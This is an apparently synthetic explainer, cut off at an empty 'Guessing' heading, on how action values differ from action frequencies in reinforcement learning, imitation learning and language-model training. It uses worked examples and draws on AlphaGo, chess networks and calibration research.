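# Action Values and Action Frequencies in Reinforcement Learning and Language Models

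## What are an action's value and its frequency?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that collect reward. Its central quantity is an action's value, the reward an agent can expect from taking it. Imitation learning, a neighbouring field, starts from a record of what people or machines did. Its basic quantity is an action's frequency, the share of recorded cases in which they took it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to imitate by predicting text that people wrote, and most then train on rewards. At each step, a model computes a score for every word it might write next. Nobody can tell from the form of those scores alone whether they track how good a continuation is or how common it was.

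### Value

An agent in some situation, called a state and written s, takes an action, a. Its environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the action or its outcome. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking a in s. A policy can be a lookup table or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a more general form, in which a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. It adds that work on language models sets this factor to 1 in practice, which leaves a plain sum.

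The value of an action is the return to expect after taking it and then following a stated policy:

Qπ(s, a) = expected return, if the agent starts in s, takes a, and follows π afterwards

An action's value is defined only given what the agent will do afterward. If the whole problem is a single choice, there are no later actions, so the definition doesn't need this condition.

The value of a situation, Vπ(s), is the average of the values of all the actions in it, weighted by each action's probability under the policy. An action's advantage is the difference Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s). A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average choice. The best achievable value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes a and from then on acts as well as any policy could. An agent that knew Q* for every action could act optimally by always picking the action with the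 highest Q*.

In practice, one has to estimate action values. The simplest method in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) is to take the action, follow the policy to the end of the episode, record the return, and average the returns over many such runs. Every method needs someone or something to supply the rewards.

### Frequency

Frequencies need no rewards at all. Given a dataset of situations and the actions taken in them, the frequency of a in s is

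f(a | s) = count(s, a) / count(s)

that is, the number of times the dataset contains action a in situation s, divided by the number of times it contains s. The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, and it is often a mixture of many people or systems. How often an action succeeds is a different matter, and the name for that is its success rate. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, and the task ends there, the success rate is the action's value. Part of the confusion between the two quantities must come from this case, since both are then shares of counted cases, lying between 0 and 1.

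Behavioural cloning means training a policy to predict the recorded actions. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) states the usual set-up: that paper assumes recorded situations and actions and no access to the rewards. For each recorded action, training charges the policy the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. The average charge is the cross-entropy loss. Take one situation, and write f(a) for the frequencies and p(a) for the policy's probabilities. Then

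loss = −Σ f(a) log p(a) = −Σ f(a) log f(a) + Σ f(a) log [f(a) / p(a)]

The first term on the right does not contain p, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals f, so the loss is lowest exactly when the policy's probabilities equal the recorded frequencies.

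A policy stored as a table can match the action frequencies in the data exactly. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the solution as the count ratio above, with equal probabilities for all actions in any situation missing from the data. A neural network has to apply what it learned in one situation to others like it, so its match is approximate, and how close it gets depends on the data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats cloning with this loss as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model under which the data are most probable. If the set of policies under consideration includes the demonstrator's own, an upper bound on the squared distance between the learned policy and the demonstrator's falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This bound guarantees similarity to the demonstrator, regardless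 of how well the demonstrator performs.

### One record, two rankings

Suppose we have a record of 1,000 choices between two actions, A and B. The cases are comparable in that nobody saved B for the easy ones, so differences in the results come from the actions. Each case ends after one choice, which earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Action | Times taken | Frequency | Successes | Value |
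|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.9 | 360 | 0.4 |
| B | 100 | 0.1 | 70 | 0.7 |

A cloned policy minimises −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), where p is its probability of choosing A. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), so p = 0.9. The clone succeeds in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43 of cases. The people who made the record also succeeded 430 times in 1,000, because the clone chooses each action as often as they did. A policy that always picks B succeeds 70% of the time.

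The clone's average is 0.43, so A has an advantage of −0.03 and B has an advantage of +0.27. The policy that always picks B has an average of 0.7, so A's advantage is −0.3 and B's is zero. The advantages differ only because the averages do, since the values of A and B are the same in both comparisons.

Values and frequencies can look alike inside a network because both can be represented by one number per action. A network that outputs probabilities first computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. In a perfect clone, the logit for A is higher than the logit for B by log 9, or about 2.2. Given the same situation, a network trained to estimate values would output 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B. The action with the highest number would therefore be A in the clone but B in the value network.

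Frequency properly bears on value only by affecting how precisely we can estimate it. With 900 trials, the standard error of A's success rate is about 1.6 percentage points, while with 100 trials, B's is about 4.6. (The example treats both rates as exact.) If nobody took an action, its frequency is known to be zero, but its value is unknown.

### What changes each quantity

Suppose B turns out to be expensive, so the people in charge subtract 0.4 from the reward for each use. B's value drops from 0.7 to 0.3, below A's 0.4, so A is now the best choice. The frequencies stay at 0.9 and 0.1 because they describe what people did last year, and the clone doesn't change either.

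Suppose a second group of demonstrators faces the same rewards but chooses B in 800 of 1,000 comparable cases. The frequencies of A and B are now 0.2 and 0.8, but their values are still 0.4 and 0.7. A policy cloned from this group succeeds 64% of the time. It succeeds more often than the first clone only because its demonstrators happened to favour the better action.

This separation holds for single choices. Over several steps, an action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards, and a policy cloned from demonstrators depends on how often they chose each action. Suppose a failed A leaves time for one more attempt, a failed B does not, and second attempts succeed at the same rates as first ones. If the agent would follow a failed A with another A, the value of opening with A is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, which is less than B's 0.7. If the agent would switch to B, the value is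 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, which is more than B's. The value is about 0.66 for the clone of the first group and about 0.78 for the clone of the second, so replacing the demonstrators reverses the order of the two actions. The best achievable value of opening with A is 0.82 in every case, because it assumes the best possible continuation.

Frequencies in a situation sum to one, so B can become more common only if another action becomes rarer. Values don't have to sum to one, and their total has no meaning. In the one-step example, adding 10 to every reward changes the values from 0.4 and 0.7 to 10.4 and 10.7 but doesn't affect any decision or advantage. If an agent can make a task last longer, however, adding a bonus at every step can change its decisions, because it earns more by taking longer. A frequency of 0.9 can be interpreted on its own, but a value of 0.4 is good or bad only in comparison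 with the values of the alternatives.

### Where language models fit

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing one, appending it and repeating. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the vocabulary above. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and the environment only appends the chosen token. In the case the paper studies, a reward arrives only once the text is complete.

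Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its value is the reward it earns. The value of a single token is the average reward of the complete answers that the model would write from that point. If a model finishes a half-written solution ten times and three of the results are correct, a fair estimate of the value at that point is 0.3. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) points out that there are too many possible outputs for a table, or even a network, to evaluate each one, though value ideas are still used in other forms.

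Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses frequencies. Murphy describes it as behavioural cloning on a fixed body of text, and it produces a base model. The text itself supplies the correct next token, so no reward is needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion for its Olmo 3 models, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The institute also repeated higher-quality documents in the pretraining mix. The frequencies therefore differ from those of the internet as a whole, because developers assembled the dataset with some idea of quality in mind.

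Supervised fine-tuning also uses frequencies, but from a new set of demonstrators. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict the responses using the same cross-entropy loss. In the recipe for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute, the loss is computed only on the assistant's side of the conversation, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage. Whoever picks the demonstrations presumably picks good ones, so a judgement of value shapes the dataset. But the training step doesn't use that judgement, so it trains the model to imitate any poor demonstrations in the dataset just as closely as good ones.

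Training on human preferences is the first stage to use values. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to their choices. In the standard formula, which Murphy sets out, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to about 73%. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so these rewards too have no natural zero. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. The frequencies learned by imitation still influence the policy, because training starts from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned one, and a KL penalty with strength β penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from that model's. Some recipes skip the separate reward model and train the policy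 directly on the pairs, which is known as direct preference optimization. The Olmo 3 procedure does this with 150 thousand pairs.

Training on verifiable rewards also uses values. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns pass or fail. With rewards of 1 and 0, the value of a situation is again a success rate, the model's chance of passing from there. A common method has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, often about eight, and estimates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common in this kind of training, and that many developers turn them off entirely.

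Real training recipes mix these stages. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained one final model to match the specialists' probabilities, so the final model imitates policies that reward had already changed. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some forms of reinforcement learning can be rewritten as predicting the model's own successful answers, with the same loss as pretraining. A model trained with a prediction loss may therefore have learned more than what was common in human writing. The model reproduces the frequencies of whatever dataset it receives, and if a reward decided which answers went into that dataset, those frequencies already carry some information about value.

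## What goes wrong when frequency stands in for value?

Offline reinforcement learning means finding a good policy from a fixed record, without collecting new data. A hospital with ten years of case files is in this position because it can't experiment freely on patients. In the record of 1,000 choices between A and B, ranking by frequency picks A, which gives 30 fewer successes per 100 cases than B. Hardly anyone who could see the success rates would choose this way. The more common mistakes come from methods that use the rewards but whose results still depend on how often each action was taken.

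### Rare actions

B's low frequency makes the estimate of its value less certain, but doesn't make the value low. B's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than A's, about six times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the record were ten times as long with the same proportions, the frequencies would stay at 0.9 and 0.1, but the standard errors of the two success rates would fall from 1.6 and 4.6 points to about 0.5 and 1.4.

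Rare actions cause serious problems when a record contains many of them. Suppose this record also contains twenty other actions, each tried twice with a true success rate of 30%. Each has a 9% chance of succeeding both times, so the chance that at least one does is about 85%. A rule that picks the action with the highest recorded success rate will then usually pick one that succeeded both times but has a value of 0.3.

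*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this failure and gives the standard remedy, pessimism, which ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Two successes in two trials give a 95% bound of only 0.22, because an action with that success rate would still succeed twice in a row 5% of the time. A's bound is about 0.37 and B's is about 0.62, so the rule picks B. It heavily penalises actions that got lucky in a few trials, penalises B only a little, and doesn't favour A for being common.

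Such lucky results can mislead a learner even in one-step problems, according to *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). The paper proves that a penalty that properly measures uncertainty removes this source of loss. The remaining loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy's choices. In the example, the record needs enough trials of B but can have few trials of the other twenty actions.

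Over several steps the problem gets worse, because value estimates feed into each other. Q-learning, a widely used way to learn values, moves its estimate for an action towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next situation s′. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is dangerous offline. The maximum can fall on an action that nobody took in s′. A network still outputs a number for that action, extrapolated from other cases, and no recorded outcome exists to correct it. If the number is 0.9 and the truth is 0.2, the error enters the target for the action that led to s′, then the target for the action before that. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate.

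*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a policy trained on these estimates will learn to choose the overrated actions, and suggests limiting how far the policy can move from the behaviour policy. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes computing the targets from actions whose estimates are less uncertain.

Caution about rare actions is therefore justified in offline learning, but staying close to the behaviour policy is a crude form of caution because it measures uncertainty by relative frequency. In the tenfold record, B would make up the same share of choices and so be discouraged just as strongly, even though 1,000 trials would now put its value within a point or two of 70%.

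### Keeping only the successes

A cheap way to use rewards without estimating any values is to discard the failures and clone what is left. The record contains 430 successes, and 360 of them came from A. The clone of the successes therefore chooses A 84% of the time and succeeds in about 45% of cases, up from 43%. In general,

share of successes = frequency × success rate / average success rate

which for A is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.43. The filter does favour B, but A starts with a ninefold lead.

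Repeating the process helps. In each round, the newest clone makes fresh choices and is retrained on only the successful ones, which multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

| Rounds of filtering | Odds of A against B | Probability of A | Success rate of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 43% |
| 1 | 5.1 | 84% | 45% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 75% | 48% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 63% | 51% |
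| 4 | 0.96 | 49% | 55% |

B takes the lead only after four rounds, and A's probability doesn't fall below 1% until the thirteenth. Estimating the two values from the original record would have identified B as the better action. The start is slow because of the old frequencies. Ordinary reward training has a similar problem because it also weights its updates by the policy's current probabilities.

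Several research groups have built the filter into a network by making the return one of its inputs. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to predict the recorded action from the situation, the return that followed and the number of steps it took. To use the network, one enters a high return as input. If a table replaced the network, its output for action a would be the share of recorded stretches that began with a, among those that began in the same situation and earned the same return in the same number of steps. That share is still an action frequency, taken over part of the data.

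Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote the resulting policy as

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the behaviour policy and g is the requested return. Asking for a return of 1 in the running example gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.43, the same 84% as before. One of their own examples is starker. With round numbers, let a good action succeed 90% of the time and a poor one 10%, and let the demonstrators choose the good action in only 10% of cases. The two products are then equal, so the policy that aims for success picks each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of cases, when 90% was available. Changing the request can't fix this, because the only returns on record are 0 and 1.

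The method works well where luck plays little part. If an action in a given situation always has the same result, then an episode that earned the best return is a recipe for earning it again, however rare that episode was. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the policy falls short of the requested return by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α is the share of recorded episodes that earned the requested return, and H is the number of steps. The formula also assumes that the requested return falls by the amount of each reward as it arrives. If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero. In the running example, ε is 0.4 because A usually fails but succeeds 40% of the time. The bound is then about 1.7, but the return can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

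When outcomes depend on chance, filtering episodes by return keeps lucky decisions along with good ones. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task with three actions, all equally common in the data. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. Among the recorded episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble. A policy cloned from those episodes earns −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the filter removes every lost gamble, so the gamble always earns 1 in the episodes that remain.

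Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups so that an episode's group carries no information about how chance events turned out. It replaces each episode's return with the average return of its group. In the gambling task, a group could hold all the episodes that used the same action, wins and losses together, so their average return estimates that action's value. The researchers compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned network that also takes the episode's history as input, and with CQL, a pessimistic method that learns values. The best possible score on each task is 1.

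| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four row shows that using values does not guarantee that a method wins. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found something similar on standard robotics benchmarks. Methods that learn values did better on most of the datasets, but the Decision Transformer beat them on a hand-manipulation task with only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the value methods recovered. Imitating the better examples is sensible when the data are few, good and not much affected by luck.

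### When the cases differ

So far the example has assumed that nobody saved B for the easy cases. Suppose that somebody did, and that the same 1,000 choices break down like this:

| | A: successes / cases | A: success rate | B: successes / cases | B: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 144 / 180 | 80% | 68 / 90 | 76% |
| Hard cases | 216 / 720 | 30% | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| All cases | 360 / 900 | 40% | 70 / 100 | 70% |

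Action A is better than action B in both easy and hard cases, yet B looks far better overall because nine in ten of its cases were easy, compared with one in five of A's. Difficulty affected both the choice of action and the result, which statisticians call confounding. The difference in overall success rates therefore reflects the difficulty of the cases more than the quality of the actions.

Of the 1,000 cases, 270 were easy and 730 were hard. On that mix, always choosing A would succeed in 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.3 = 43.5% of cases, and always choosing B would succeed in 35%. Anyone who switched to B because of its 70% success rate would succeed half as often as they expected, and less often than the original decision-makers, who succeeded in 43% of cases. Here the more frequent action is also the better one, so someone who ignored the rewards and copied the majority would have done well.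 That is partly luck, because the decision-makers could have chosen A from habit, but their choices may reflect things they noticed and never wrote down.

Pessimism doesn't protect against this error, because B's lower bound of 0.62 allows only for chance, and the error has another cause. A record a thousand times larger would only narrow the interval around the same misleading 70%.

Q(s, a) depends on the situation, so the solution is to compare actions within the same situation. If the record includes the difficulty of each case, one can treat easy and hard cases as different situations and compare A with B within each. (B's 20% in hard cases comes from only ten trials and has a standard error of about 13 points, so an analyst would want more data before ruling B out.) If nobody recorded the difficulty, no calculation on the record can recover it. The reliable solution then is to collect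 new data in which a coin toss picks the action, so that both actions get the same mix of cases on average.

Missing information also hurts imitation, though less in this example. A clone that can't observe difficulty chooses A 90% of the time in every case and succeeds in about 42.7% of them. The demonstrators did slightly better with the same overall frequencies because they used B mostly in easy cases, where choosing it reduces the chance of success less.

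### Joining pieces of different episodes

Values can also reveal a good plan that nobody in the record carried out. Take three recorded episodes, with situations numbered s1 to s5:

- s2 → s3, return 10
- s1 → s4, return 5
- s1 → s2 → s5, return 0

Only one episode contains the move from s1 to s2, and that episode earned 0. A filter that keeps the best episode from s1 would keep the one that went to s4, and the resulting policy earns 5. Setting a return-conditioned policy's target to 10 at s1 doesn't work either, since no episode that started there earned 10.

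The move from s1 to s2 has a value of 5 under the behaviour policy. In the data, one continuation from s2 is worth 10 and one is worth 0, so someone who chose between them as the demonstrators did would average 5. Letting a clone play on from s2 would give an estimate of the same number. By that measure, going to s2 is exactly as good as going to s4. But the move's best achievable value is 10, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the mistake of going on to s5. Q-learning finds this value by taking the maximum at s2, which is 10, and passing it back to the move from s1. The resulting policy goes s1 → s2 → s3, a route that appears nowhere in the data.

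Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this kind of joining in a simulated task in which a point moves around a wall to reach a goal. One dataset held episodes that led from the start to the top of the area and others that led from the left side to the goal. A return-conditioned policy given only the current position did almost as well as the value methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because its input includes the route so far, and every recorded episode that began that way had continued away from the goal. The researchers then added a third group of episodes, larger than either of the others, that left the start in an unhelpful direction. The position-only policy then failed too, because its earlier success had come from copying the most common first move, which had happened to be the right one. One of the value methods, which includes a cloning term, also struggled.

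The difference between filtering whole episodes and learning values step by step grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row and the demonstrators get each one right half the time. Only about one episode in 1,024 is correct throughout, so a filter needs thousands of episodes to find a few good ones. But each correct step appears in about half of the episodes, so a method that learns values step by step can assemble the full sequence from a few episodes.

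Taking the maximum selects the 10 at s2, but it also selects overestimated actions, so a method that joins pieces of different episodes may include pieces that don't exist. The joining is sound only if s2 is the same situation in both episodes. If the episode that began at s2 started with a full tank of fuel, and a traveller from s1 arrives with an empty one, the return of 10 isn't available and the record is confounded again.

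### Go

Board games are good for measuring these effects because the rules supply the reward and a computer can play millions of games. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are far too many combinations to search exhaustively. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes AlphaGo, a program DeepMind announced in January 2016 that has separate networks for frequencies and for values.

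The researchers first trained a 13-layer network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then copied the network and trained the copy on reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Because the two had started out identical, the improvement came from the training on wins and losses. Without any search, the copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best previous network trained only to predict recorded moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

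The researchers last trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position if the self-play network plays both sides. Its output is therefore a value under a stated policy. When first trained on positions from human games, the network memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then used 30 million positions instead, each from a different self-play game, and the errors became 0.226 and 0.234.

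During a match, AlphaGo looks ahead by simulating many lines of play. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), with u proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation so far of the positions reached through a move. P is the human-move network's probability for that move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Human frequency therefore steers the early search, and its influence fades as the visits add up. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is also a count, but one that rises mainly because of high values.

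Silver and colleagues also tried swapping the networks. The human-move network worked better than the self-play network for suggesting moves to the search, even though it was a much weaker player. They guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. Human move frequencies were less useful for judging positions, where a value network based on self-play beat one based on the human-move network.

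In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The formula above gives such an unlikely move a very small bonus. If the human-move network gives an ordinary move a probability of 30%, the search can visit that move about 3,000 times before its bonus falls to that of an untried 1-in-10,000 move. A blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), argues that the move must have had a very high value to make up for its small bonus. The post attributes this high value to the value network, because AlphaGo's other way of evaluating positions relied on a fast imitation of human play. This explanation is inferred from the published design, but the inference is hard to avoid.

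Lee believed that AlphaGo "was based on probability calculation" until he saw the move, according to a quotation on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. In the fourth game he played move 78, which Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000, and won. Neither figure measures how strong the move was. Most moves that experts almost never play are bad, and a program that preferred rare moves would lose quickly.

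### Chess

AlphaGo's networks differed in their training data as well as in what they predicted. A later chess experiment came closer to varying only the prediction target. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from Lichess games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained three networks of the same kind, with about 9 million parameters each. One predicted the value of each move, another predicted the value of each position, and the third predicted which move Stockfish rated best. None searched ahead during play, although the position-value network evaluated the position after each legal move.

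With data from one million games, the move-value network solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, the position-value network 77.5%, and the cloning network 65.7%. But the move-value network had more training examples. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games yielded 1.6 billion move values but only about 55 million positions or best moves. The experiment was therefore repeated with 40 million examples for each network, and the trained networks played each other. Their ratings are in Elo, a scale on which a player rated 250 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 80% of the available game points.

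| Network predicts | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

With equal amounts of data, the move-value network's lead over cloning shrank by about half, and the two value networks performed equally well.

The cloning network copied the moves of Stockfish, an engine that chose each one for having the highest value, so this result doesn't show that values beat human frequencies. The network's training labels were as accurate as the value labels but less informative. Suppose two moves give winning chances of 71% and 70%, and a third loses the queen. The value labels show that the second move is nearly as good as the first, while the cloning label marks the first as correct and treats the other two as equally wrong.

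Ruoss and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this loss of information. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, though they didn't test this. The value networks probably also benefit from using about 30 times as much computation per decision, since each runs once for every legal move, while the cloning network runs only once.

For some purposes, human move frequencies are the right target. A sparring partner for a club player should make the mistakes club players make, so an engine that always finds the best move is useless for this. Maia, a family of networks from 2020, predicts human moves at nine skill levels, and its successor Maia-2 covers the levels with one model. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) introduced Allie, which learned from 91 million Lichess games. Allie has the structure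 of a language model, with chess moves as its tokens. Its training started from the weights of GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, and it receives both players' ratings at the start of each game.

Allie's network has a policy output, which gives the probability of each move a human might make, and a separate value output, which predicts the result of the game. A tempting blunder can therefore get a high probability even though the position after it gets a low value. The value output learned only from the results of human games, so it estimates how a position turns out when people play it. A position that is lost against perfect defence may still get a high value if human opponents usually fail to find that defence.

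Sampling from the move probabilities alone didn't match the strongest players, so Zhang and colleagues added a search like AlphaGo's. The search combines the two outputs and runs longer in positions where a human would think longer. In 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, from near-beginners to grandmaster level, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 Elo points.

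## What do a pretrained language model's probabilities measure?

A base model, one trained only to predict text, estimates how often each possible token would come next in text like its training data. These probabilities don't measure whether the resulting sentence is true or useful, or would earn a reward. After "If you swallow chewing gum, it stays in your stomach for", a good predictor gives "seven" a high probability because people often write "seven years", even in articles that debunk the myth.

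*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, which means approximating the distribution that some data came from. A model is calibrated if, of all the tokens it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out to be the next token, and likewise for every other probability. The cross-entropy loss pushes models towards calibration because it is lowest when probabilities match frequencies.

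Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct, but the match was worse afterwards. In this test, the pretrained model's probability for a continuation was also a fair estimate of the chance that it was correct, presumably because exam questions on the internet usually come with the correct answer.

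### More than counting

Some early language models did work by counting. Trigram models, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider how such a model would finish two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model's input is only "out of", so it must treat both sentences alike, and it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

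A longer context would fix this, but then there would be nothing to count. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, while the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used contain at most about 3 × 10¹³ of them. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but a prompt of several sentences has almost certainly never occurred before, so the ratio of counts that defines a frequency is zero divided by zero.

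A neural network overcomes this by generalising. It can give a high probability to the correct sum of two numbers that nobody in its training data ever added, because a rule that produces correct sums also predicts the sums in that data. A base model therefore estimates a hypothetical frequency, which is how often a continuation would follow a given text in a vastly larger collection from the same sources.

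Some errors come from the network rather than from anything people wrote. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The network receives words as chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, listed the letters one by one and got the right answer.

Training text also comes from authors of very different skill, and a model's probabilities can depend on information in the prompt about the author. Suppose that specialists made 100 of the 1,000 choices between A and B, and chose B in 80 of them. Everyone else chose B in 20 of the other 900, so the totals are still 900 for A and 100 for B. A model trained on written accounts of these choices gives B a probability of 10% if the prompt contains no clue about who is choosing, and 80% if the prompt describes the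 person choosing as a specialist. This change in the prompt raises the model's success rate from 43% to 64% without any training on reward.

A weaker clue has a smaller effect. A turn of phrase nine times as common in specialists' accounts as in others would make the two groups equally likely and bring B's probability to about 41%. Allie, the chess model described above, receives both players' ratings for much the same reason. Conversely, a prompt full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

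The probability of a particular wording also depends on how many other ways there are to phrase the same answer. Suppose a model is asked what 2 divided by 4 is, and it gives 15% each to "0.5", "1/2", "one half" and "a half", and 25% to "2", the result of dividing 4 by 2. The most probable wording is wrong, even though the right answer has a total probability of 60%. To find the probability of an answer, one has to add up the probabilities of all its wordings. Kalai and colleagues avoid this step in their mathematics by assuming that there is only one way to write each fact. Longer answers also tend to be less probable, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. If each token of a 20-token explanation has a probability of 90%, the whole explanation has a probability of only 12%.

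### When prediction earns the reward

Suppose a model is rewarded for prediction: it names one token and earns 1 if that token comes next in the text and 0 otherwise. A token's value is then the probability that it comes next, so value and frequency are the same. In the running example, someone rewarded this way for predicting the demonstrators' choices should always name A, because naming A has a value of 0.9, even though taking A still has a value of 0.4.

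Even with this reward, the best policy doesn't reproduce the frequencies. If one token follows a context 70% of the time and another follows it 30%, always naming the first earns 0.70 on average, while naming each as often as it occurs earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Pretraining instead uses a logarithmic score, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The table compares the two scores for the same context.

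| Probability of the first token | Average reward for naming tokens at this rate | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ |

The average right-or-wrong reward keeps rising as the model puts more probability on the more common token. The average logarithmic score is highest when that probability is 0.7, the token's true frequency, and falls without limit as the probability approaches 1, because the second token sometimes comes next. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if it is highest on average when the stated probabilities match the true ones.

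Choosing a token is a separate step from computing the probabilities, and whoever runs the model decides how to do it, in most systems by setting a temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. The network and its probabilities are the same in both cases. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the software chooses A nine times in ten at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0, and neither setting uses the fact that B succeeds more often.

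### Guessing

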